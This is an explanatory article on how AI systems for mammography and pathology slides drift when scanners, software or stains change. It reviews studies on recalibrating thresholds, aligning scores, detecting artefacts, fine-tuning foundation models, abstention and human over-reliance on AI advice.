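Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how image-analysis systems behave after deployment. Programmes X-ray thousands of mostly healthy women a month, usually in the same four views. The system uses a fixed decision threshold, so a service can compare the system's results from month to month. In many countries, two human readers also examine every mammogram, so the service can compare the system's results with the readers' on the same images.

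The first figure to watch is the recall rate, the share of women whom a reader or system would call back for further tests. (This is different from "recall" in the F1 score.) Calculating it doesn't require a diagnosis, so a jump shows up within weeks. A missed cancer may go undetected until the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening, three years later in the UK.

### A threshold from 2016 in use in 2023

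Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The system would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% recalled by the first human readers. It performed similarly on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But among the Hologic machines, it would have recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women X-rayed on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 X-rayed on the newer Selenia Dimensions. That gap is far too large to be chance, although the two machines were used on different women.

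The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites belonging to two services, between November 2023 and February 2024. It ran silently, meaning that it scored the images but nobody used the results in a woman's care. The starting threshold came from the older data. After about two weeks the researchers compared recall rates, found the system's far too high and chose a new threshold for each service:

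| Recall rate | Service 1, system | Service 1, first readers | Service 2, system | Service 2, first readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

One target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first readers'. Service 1 barely met it. Service 2 was still more than five points above its first readers, so the recalibration only partly worked there.

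The AUC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 in both the older data and the silent phase. The system's ranking had not worsened, so the problem was where the threshold fell. But 0.98 is generous, because it includes only cancers that doctors confirmed within about three months. Nobody acted on the system's answers, so a cancer that only the system had spotted would have counted as a false alarm. When Kelly and colleagues followed the women in the older data for 39 months, the system's sensitivity was 54% and the first readers' was 44%.

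Kelly and colleagues name the Selenia Dimensions as one source of drift, alongside changes in how human readers behaved and in the mix of women screened, so the study doesn't establish that the new machines caused the whole rise in recalls. Cancer, for example, was more common among women screened after the threshold change than before it. The first readers' recall rate at service 1 also rose from 3.8% to 4.7% between the two periods, although nobody had changed a threshold for them.

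Some of the evidence does point to the equipment. If suspicious findings had become more common since 2016, the first readers should have recalled more women too, but their rates in London were no higher than the 5.5% in the older data. However, the readers had also become better at clearing healthy women, which weakens this argument. The 10.9% recall rate on the Selenia Dimensions in the older data is close to the rates in the silent phase, as expected if the machines caused most of the rise. Testing this directly would mean X-raying the same women on both machines, which would expose them to a second dose of radiation.

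Developers tend to set thresholds on old images because it takes years to confirm that a woman was healthy when she was screened. By then, the archive may consist largely of images from machines that hospitals are replacing. In the collection described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, a single software configuration of the Lorad Selenia accounts for 45.8% of examinations.

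### Three devices in one programme

A Swiss study avoids the gap in time by comparing machines that were in use during the same period. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023 from six sites in the canton of St. Gallen. The sites used machines made by Siemens, GE and Philips. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100.

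The median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. Differences between the women do not seem to explain the gap. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was a first screening, the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the other two.

The researchers looked for the threshold with the highest Youden index:

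J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The researchers first worked out a single threshold for all the machines, which was 23, and then a separate one for each machine. The cancers in the table include 15 that doctors diagnosed within a year of an apparently clear screening result.

| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
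|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |
| All | 18.6% | 109 of 130 | – | 12.7% | 111 of 130 |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged women by nearly a third. The detection rate rose from 4.81 to 4.90 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference of two cancers that could easily be due to chance. The rate with ordinary double reading had been 5.07 per 1,000.

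The shared threshold was too low for the Siemens machine and too high for the Philips machine. Raising it for Siemens removed almost half of the flags but made the system miss two more cancers, while lowering it for Philips let the system find four more. Even with a threshold set for the Philips machine, the system missed 8 of the 33 cancers that human readers had found on Philips images, compared with 4 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE.

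Changing the threshold cannot help if a system's scores separate cancer from healthy tissue poorly. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at the system's manufacturer told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using a system on some machines, even if it is licensed for all of them.

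The gain from separate thresholds is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same images. Using the Youden index also involves a value judgement, because with 130 cancers and 22,543 women without cancer, it treats one missed cancer as equal to about 173 false alarms. A programme might prefer a different ratio. Even 12.7% is about twice the 6.3% of women whose images the Swiss readers had discussed at a consensus meeting.

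A threshold borrowed from the wrong machine can also make a system look better than it is. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set the thresholds of three systems on Swedish images from one maker and applied them to images from another. The ranges below cover the three systems:

| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
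|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips | GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

Staff would notice the first mistake at once because it would overload the clinic. The second would reduce the workload, so a service might welcome the change while missing up to a third of the cancers it would otherwise have detected.

With all three of these systems, Philips images needed a higher threshold than GE images, whereas in St. Gallen they needed a much lower one. A service therefore can't apply a standard correction for a make of scanner, because the direction of the error also depends on the AI system.

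### Software updates

A service can change its images without buying a new machine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 British mammography machines. The machines included seven models, and each model had between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. Among the Siemens machines, the radiation dose, which affects how grainy the image is, ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting. One centre appeared to have custom image processing.

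The audit didn't test any AI systems, so these settings do not prove that a system's scores would differ. But Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one system's recall rate rose severalfold after an upgrade to the image processing, although the change was barely visible. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* had already reported that simulated double reading with that system was at least non-inferior to two human readers for every equipment maker tested. Testing across makers can evidently miss a problem introduced by a software version.

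Updating the AI system also shifts the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. This is an improvement, but a threshold chosen for the old version may no longer suit the new one.

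### Aligning new scores with old ones

Choosing a local threshold normally requires many local images, and a newly installed machine has no archive of them. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study to the Google trial, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose the threshold.

In 2023, Roschewitz and colleagues proposed a method that needs only a few hundred new examinations and no diagnoses. It rests on the assumption that if the patients are much the same as before, the overall spread of scores should be too. The method has three steps:

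1. Run the system on a set of images from the old scanner and a set from the new one, and work out what share of each set falls below any given score.
2. Match the two sets by rank, so that a score higher than 95% of the new scores corresponds to the score higher than 95% of the old ones. Straight lines fill the gaps between matched points.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way, and keep the old threshold.

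If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of old and new scores below s, then

aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and 95% of scores from the old scanner lie below it, so the system flags 5% of women. On the new scanner, 95% of scores lie below 0.55. The method converts 0.55 to 0.40, and the system again flags 5%. It no longer flags a woman with a raw score of 0.50 on the new scanner, as it would have without the conversion.

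The researchers trained a network for the test and set its threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from a Hologic scanner. They then applied it to images from three unfamiliar scanners. On an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, alignment raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from about 65% to 83%. On Siemens and GE scanners in the UK, the average stayed at about 80% and 82%, respectively. There, alignment restored the balance between missed cancers and false alarms but did not reduce the sum of the two rates. Alignment had the same effect on tissue patches from two hospitals with unfamiliar staining.

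Images from about 250 women examined on the new scanner were enough for good results, and images from 500 gave stable ones. The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. They realigned the scores each week using images from the previous two weeks, and the balance recovered quickly. On this schedule, though, scores from the first week after an update still use the old conversion.

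Moving the threshold would also have fixed the recall rate, but it would have left the scores distorted. This matters when a clinic uses the score as a probability, for instance to decide which women to see first. For one new scanner, the average gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of cancer was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 afterwards, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner.

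Alignment keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot raise the AUC. It would not have fixed the Swiss system's problem on Philips images, where some women with cancer scored too low relative to healthy women.

It also fails when the frequency of disease has changed, because it makes the system flag the same share of people as before. If a screening system that flags 5% of women were moved to a clinic for women with symptoms, where 10% have cancer, the aligned system would flag 500 of every 10,000 women. But 1,000 would have cancer, so it would miss at least 500, however well it ranked the images. A smaller rise in disease would cause a smaller error in the same direction.

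Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a service knows the new frequency of disease, it can resample the old set to match. Otherwise, they advise against automatic correction until someone has investigated the cause of the shift, and suggest waiting a few days so staff can check whether the mix of patients has changed. The same caution applies to the London recalibration, because its new thresholds came mainly from recall rates, which also rise when more women have cancer.

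### Why missed cancers stay hidden

There are too few cancers to check quickly whether the system has begun to miss them. In the London study, human readers' recalls led to 73 cancer diagnoses among 9,266 women (0.79%).

At the starting threshold, the system flagged about 440 of 3,678 women. At the 6.5% rate in the older data, it would have flagged about 240. Chance would move that figure by only about 30 either way, so it doesn't explain the increase.

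At a rate of 0.79%, the same 3,678 women would include about 29 cancers. If the system's sensitivity for these cancers fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about six instead of three. A system still at 90% would miss six or more about 6% of the time by chance. One that had dropped to 80% would miss five or fewer almost half the time, so its results would often look normal. To detect such a drop reliably, a service would need about 200 cancers before the change and 200 after it, or roughly 25,000 women in each period. The two London services together would take about five months to screen that many.

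Even that estimate assumes that a human reader finds the cancers the system misses. Once a system replaces one of the two readers, some of these cancers will go undetected until they cause symptoms. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports that after almost 800,000 repeat screenings in the Netherlands, 298 women were diagnosed before their next screening with a cancer that had been visible and should have led to a referral, or about four per 10,000 screenings. If a scanner change doubled that rate, a service that screens 10,000 women would have about four extra cases to notice, spread over the months or years before the next round.

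Very large programmes also measure changes in cancer detection less precisely than changes in recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares German women whose readers used AI with women whose readers did not. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from −6.5% to +1.7%, while the interval for cancer detection is about three times as wide, from +5.7% to +30.8%.

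A service that lowers a high recall rate may therefore miss more cancers without noticing. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* estimates this trade-off for Dutch radiologists, who judge 2.26% of examinations abnormal. Lowering that rate by one percentage point would miss about 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 women, while raising it by one point would find about 0.29 more. The loss per point is probably smaller at London's much higher rates, because each extra recall finds fewer cancers as the rate rises.

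There is also no single correct recall rate to aim for. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies in which programmes with AI recalled from 21% fewer to 13% more women than those without it. The review attributes the direction of the change to the choice of threshold and how disagreements between readers are handled, not to the algorithm. A service needs its own baseline for each machine. Human readers' recall rates for the same women help to show whether the patients have changed.

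One way to avoid the problem is to leave the machines unchanged. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a commercial system in Aberdeen in 2023 as an extra check after routine double reading. They paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during the study. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the system beforehand, but the team lacked both the time and the approvals, so they kept thresholds based on the site's older data.

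The system flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the older data. The researchers could not tell whether normal variation or a software change before the study began explained the difference. The consequences for women were limited because senior readers reviewed the 1,345 cases that only the system had flagged. They recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. Three-year figures on cancers diagnosed between screenings were not available when the study appeared.

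A pause of seven months is feasible, but a mammography machine stays in use for years and will need updates. Mackenzie and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI system throughout its life. They also warn that a service cannot always reverse a software update if the AI system performs worse afterwards.

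## Trials of remedies

Setting a new threshold or aligning scores can correct a change that affects every image from a machine, but neither helps with a fold on a single slide. Developers have tried four other remedies: leaving out the flawed regions, training on more varied images, making foundation models less sensitive to differences in stain and scanner, and passing doubtful cases to a person.

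### Finding flawed regions and leaving them out

A separate network can screen the patches first, so that the diagnostic system receives only those without flaws. In 2024, Kanwal and colleagues built such a detector for damaged tissue, blur, folds, air bubbles and stray blood. They trained one network per flaw on 55 bladder cancer slides from Rotterdam, then combined the outputs and chose a threshold that favoured sensitivity.

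On unseen data, the detector had a sensitivity of 97.93% and an F1 score of 86.15%. If both figures describe the same patches, its precision was about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the patches it flagged were free of artefacts. Running several networks also took more computing than using one for all five flaws.

GrandQC, an open-source tool from the same year, outlines flaws pixel by pixel. One network finds the tissue at low magnification, and another marks folds, blur, dark spots, pen marks and air bubbles within it. Its developers used slides from 19 centres and from TCGA. Borrecho and colleagues ran the published version, without retraining, on all 544 biopsy slides from one day's work in Coimbra. They added a script to calculate how much of the tissue each flaw affects. The analysis took a median of 24 seconds per slide on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. The tool flagged a median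 of 1.46% of the tissue, mostly for dark spots and blur.

Automated checking costs less than manual checking, for which Borrecho and colleagues cite an estimate of one full-time employee for every three or four busy scanners. They also cite scanning error rates from 0.27% to 29.5%, so some laboratories would benefit much more from automated checking than others.

*SlideInspect* (Scotto, Patti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rates each slide green, yellow or red and suggests a new scan for blur, a new coverslip for bubbles or dust, or a new section for folds. The researchers used 3,036 slides with four kinds of stain, and the test set included slides from centres that had supplied none of the training images. Processing took an average of 72.7 seconds per slide, or about 20 hours for 1,000 slides on one machine. Cutting a new section uses up tissue, and a small biopsy may have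 little left.

### Better detection does not guarantee better diagnosis

These figures describe how well the tools find artefacts, but fewer studies measure whether the diagnosis improves. The Coimbra laboratory had no diagnostic AI in routine use, and Borrecho and colleagues did not test any. They cite earlier work in which removing flawed patches raised the AUC for detecting metastases and classifying lung cancer from 0.88 to between 0.92 and 0.93. That is a substantial gain, but even when average performance improves, removing patches can discard the only visible evidence of disease in a few patients.

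Suppose a tumour covers just three patches, all of them in a fold, and a detector removes 90% of folded patches. If the three detections are independent, the chance that it deletes the whole tumour is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

The detections are probably not independent, because patches from the same fold look alike. If the detector always classified all three the same way, it would delete the whole tumour 90% of the time.

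Deleting folded patches does no extra harm if the fold already prevents the diagnostic system from detecting the tumour. If the system would have detected half of such tumours despite the fold, deletion would cause it to miss about 36 more in every 100. A detector that removed only half of the folded patches would delete the whole tumour 12.5% of the time, but it would leave more folded tissue that the diagnostic system could misclassify.

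A quality score for the whole slide would not reveal the loss. Three patches out of 1,000 are 0.3% of the tissue, and Borrecho and colleagues rate a slide "perfect" if flaws affect less than 1%. A safer design would show the pathologist which areas it had removed and request a new scan or section before anyone relied on a negative result.

### Training on varied images and standardising stain

Developers can also keep the flawed regions and use augmentation to prepare the network for them. During training, software alters each image at random, for example by blurring it or changing its colours, and keeps the original diagnosis. This lengthens training somewhat but adds no work once the system is in use. The alterations must not be too strong. If blur hides the only tumour cells in a patch still labelled "tumour", the network learns to report cancer where none is visible.

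Stain normalisation changes the image at the time of use instead. Software separates the haematoxylin from the eosin, as described earlier, and gives both the colour and strength they have on a reference slide. For strength, the correction is

new amount = old amount × (reference strength ÷ slide strength)

If strong haematoxylin staining measures 0.8 on the slide and 1.2 on the reference, a nucleus at 0.6 becomes 0.9.

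The same formula explains why normalisation does not remove folds. Suppose flat tissue measures 0.2 and a fold with three layers measures 0.6. After the correction they measure 0.3 and 0.9, so the fold is still three times as dense as its surroundings. Blur also remains, because changing colours cannot restore lost detail. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* adds that colour-based methods do not directly address differences in optics, resolution or compression, and may suppress colour information that matters for the diagnosis.

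The clearest gains from augmentation come from tests that used the same kind of flaw as the training. Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred mammograms and tested them on mammograms blurred with the same filter. Parreño Centeno and colleagues took their artefacts from real slides, but pasted them onto both the training and test images. Neither experiment shows that training on one kind of flaw, such as blur, helps a network handle another, such as a thread.

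Some evidence from naturally occurring variation suggests that remedies for stain differences help only partly. As described earlier, stain correction reduced but did not eliminate errors in the tests by Kömen and colleagues, and including a few slides with varied stains in training helped with soft tissue tumours. Neither study measured the gain on real folds or blur. To do so, researchers would have to leave one flaw out of training and then test the network on slides where that flaw occurred naturally.

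### Fine-tuning foundation models

Fine-tuning means training an existing network a little further. In July 2026, researchers at the company Waiv reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that their method raised the mean PathoROB index across ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87. The index compares the influence of biology with that of the hospital.

Fine-tuning had a clear effect on Phikon-v2 on the Camelyon slides. The researchers used software to group the patches by similarity, then scored how well the groups matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the groups scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for diagnosis (tumour or normal tissue). Afterwards they scored 0.01 and 0.67, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. The method worked less well on the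 older Phikon. Its diagnosis score on the same slides rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so the hospital still had more influence than the diagnosis.

Gains on practical tasks were much smaller than gains in the index. The paper reports a 43% improvement in overall performance, but this figure is based on the models' rankings, and a slight improvement can move a model up several places when scores are close. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Calibration improved for five models and worsened for the other five.

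Other researchers cannot repeat the procedure. The paper had no method section as of September 2026, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, and Waiv had not released its training code. Waiv has released two of the ten fine-tuned models, so others can test those.

SPECTRA, which a team at the company Sophont published in November 2026, comes with a full description and code. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* explains how it uses the PLISM slides, which show matching tissue with many stains and scanners. At each step, software picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 places on the tissue. For every patch in one version, the model has to find its counterpart among the 900 patches in the other. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the scanner does not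 help. In simplified form, the training error for one patch is

error = −ln(e^(m/0.07) ÷ sum of e^(s/0.07) over all 900 candidates)

Here s is the similarity between the patch and a candidate, and m is its similarity to the true counterpart. If m is 0.9 and the other 899 candidates all have a similarity of 0.6, the counterpart contributes only 7% of the sum, and the error is 2.6. If the other candidates have a similarity of 0.3 instead, the counterpart contributes 85%, and the error falls to 0.16. Training to reduce this error therefore makes matching tissue more similar and different tissue less similar.

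Training with this method takes little computation and requires no diagnoses. It adjusts small added matrices that amount to less than 5% of the network's size, and the versions the researchers kept had trained for only 100 to 200 steps.

Five models appear in both studies, with similar results on the PathoROB index:

| Model | Original | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
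| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's values are somewhat optimistic, as its developers acknowledge, because they used the same index to decide which version of each model to keep. They also ran a more independent test with two scanners and three stains left out of training, although the models had already seen the same tissue locations. The models had to find a patch's counterpart among 256 candidates. When only the scanner differed, the success rate rose from 75–98%, depending on the model, to at least 99%. When only the stain differed, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

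The average AUC over 38 classification tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038 for all seven models, but calibration worsened for four. Scores on one set of TCGA images fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The models may have stopped using a hospital shortcut or lost useful biological detail, and the experiments cannot show which.

Fine-tuning a foundation model that a hospital already uses changes the feature vectors, so the hospital would also have to retrain the classifier that uses them and check its threshold again.

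### One-slide calibration

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, leave the foundation model unchanged and correct its feature vectors. Their method, SlideRuler, dates from October 2026 and uses other regions of the same slide as controls:

1. Pick one region to correct and use nine others from the slide as controls.
2. Compare each control with similar regions from the original scanner, and take the median difference.
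3. From that difference, predict how far the new scanner has shifted the chosen region's vector, and subtract the prediction.

The prediction in the last step relies on training slides that someone has scanned on several machines. A new slide needs only one scan.

Hou and Huang tested SlideRuler with two foundation models on 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. SlideRuler reduced the average distance between the models' vectors for the same tissue scanned on different machines by 16.3 to 38.5%. But most of this improvement remained when they replaced each slide's own controls with regions from another slide on the same scanner. The slide's own controls accounted for only 6.3 to 8.9% of the improvement.

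A general correction for each scanner may therefore do almost as well. With one of the two models, a simpler correction did better than SlideRuler, reducing the average distance from 18.7 to 9.6 rather than 11.5.

For prostate biopsies, the researchers wanted to use benign glands and supporting tissue as controls. Even when they sampled 2,048 places per scan, only 58 of 105 scans had enough of both. Too few patients qualified for the comparison of cancer grades, so the effect on diagnosis is unknown.

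### Whether the gains extend to folds and blur

In all three cases, the developers tested their own method, and none of their benchmarks isolates folds or blur. There is reason to doubt that the gains extend to these artefacts. SPECTRA learns from pairs of patches chosen to differ in stain or scanner, so it isn't systematically trained to match folded tissue with flat tissue. SlideRuler estimates a shift from the controls, so its estimate won't reflect a fold that is only in the chosen region.

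Hou and Huang state that rescanning finished slides does not test differences in staining, sectioning or preparation. Blur across an entire scan might shift all regions in a similar way. A correction could partly reverse that shift, but it could not restore lost detail.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, passing a case to a pathologist instead of answering. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 slides wrong. Abstaining on the 100 slides it is least confident about gives a pathologist 100 more slides to read. If those slides include 30 of the errors, 20 errors remain in 900 answers, and the error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 100 slides would include only about five errors, and the rate would stay at 5%.

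Referring uncertain cases to a pathologist can fail when an artefact makes a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose a system converts its score into a probability of cancer with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). A sharp image of a patch of tumour scores 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%, uncertain enough for the system to refer the case. If blur lowers the score to −2.5, the probability drops to 8%, so the system reports healthy tissue with 92% confidence and nobody reviews the case.

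In *Are you sure it's an artifact?*, Kanwal, López-Pérez and colleagues (2024) added an uncertainty estimate to a detector for blur and folds. The detector produces a range of plausible scores for each patch, and a wide range means low confidence. On unseen data, it had an F1 score of 0.996 for blur and 0.938 for folds, and the range tended to be wider when it was wrong. A laboratory could therefore delete only the patches that are almost certainly flawed, which would reduce the risk of deleting a tumour.

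But this confidence is about whether a patch has a flaw, not whether a diagnosis based on the patch is right. The evidence on diagnostic confidence is less encouraging, since vision-language models in the radiology experiments described earlier often kept giving the same wrong answer as image quality fell.

### When a person checks the answer

Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. They assessed half of the patches under time pressure. The experiment studied reliance on advice and did not test flawed images.

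In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI's advice was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the advice was right or the expert was initially wrong. The experts' overall performance still improved with the AI's help.

Time pressure made the errors from these reversals larger but did not make the reversals more common. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. An expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up a little below 50%. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

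Rosbach and colleagues distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong answer, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. The 7% covers only errors of commission, so it excludes problems that a person overlooks because the system missed them on a blurred slide.

Such misses are much harder to catch than false alarms, as the invented system from the start shows. It reads 1,000 cases and reports disease in 180, 90 of them wrongly, so a pathologist who checks the positive reports will find that half are false alarms. The software may also mark the suspicious area, which makes the check quick. The 10 missed cases are scattered among 820 negative reports, or one in 82, with no mark to show where to look. Finding them all would mean reading all 820 cases in full, which would cancel most of the time saved. Checking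 a random tenth of the negative reports would find one of the 10 on average.

### What the FDA cleared Leica's software to do

A quality check can flag a slide even when the diagnostic system reports nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one product for such checks, Leica's Aperio iQC DX, on 7 August 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). This clearance means that the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to Leica's own slide scanning system, which was already on the market.

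The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software intended to help find images that need a closer look before a pathologist reads them. It checks images from two Leica scanners for blur, striping, missing or cut-off tissue, air bubbles and pen marks. It does not check for folds or poor staining, so a badly folded slide could pass every check. The software is not for diagnosis. A technician accepts or rejects each image, and the pathologist decides whether it is good enough to read.

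On the main scanner, the software performed as follows:

| Flaw | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or cut-off tissue | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Striping | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Blur | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Air bubbles | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| Pen marks | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Even these small error rates add up over five checks. If the checks err independently, about 12% of slides with none of the five flaws will still be flagged at least once, so a laboratory that scans 1,000 such slides a day would have about 120 falsely flagged slides to review. Blur was harder to detect on antibody-stained slides from the second scanner, where sensitivity was 84.2%.

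Leica Biosystems' *Aperio iQC DX Software* page advertises that the software cuts the time technicians spend on quality control by up to 69%, based on a study with Heidelberg University. The tests in the FDA summary compared the software's flags with experts' labels but did not measure whether pathologists or diagnostic systems made fewer mistakes as a result.
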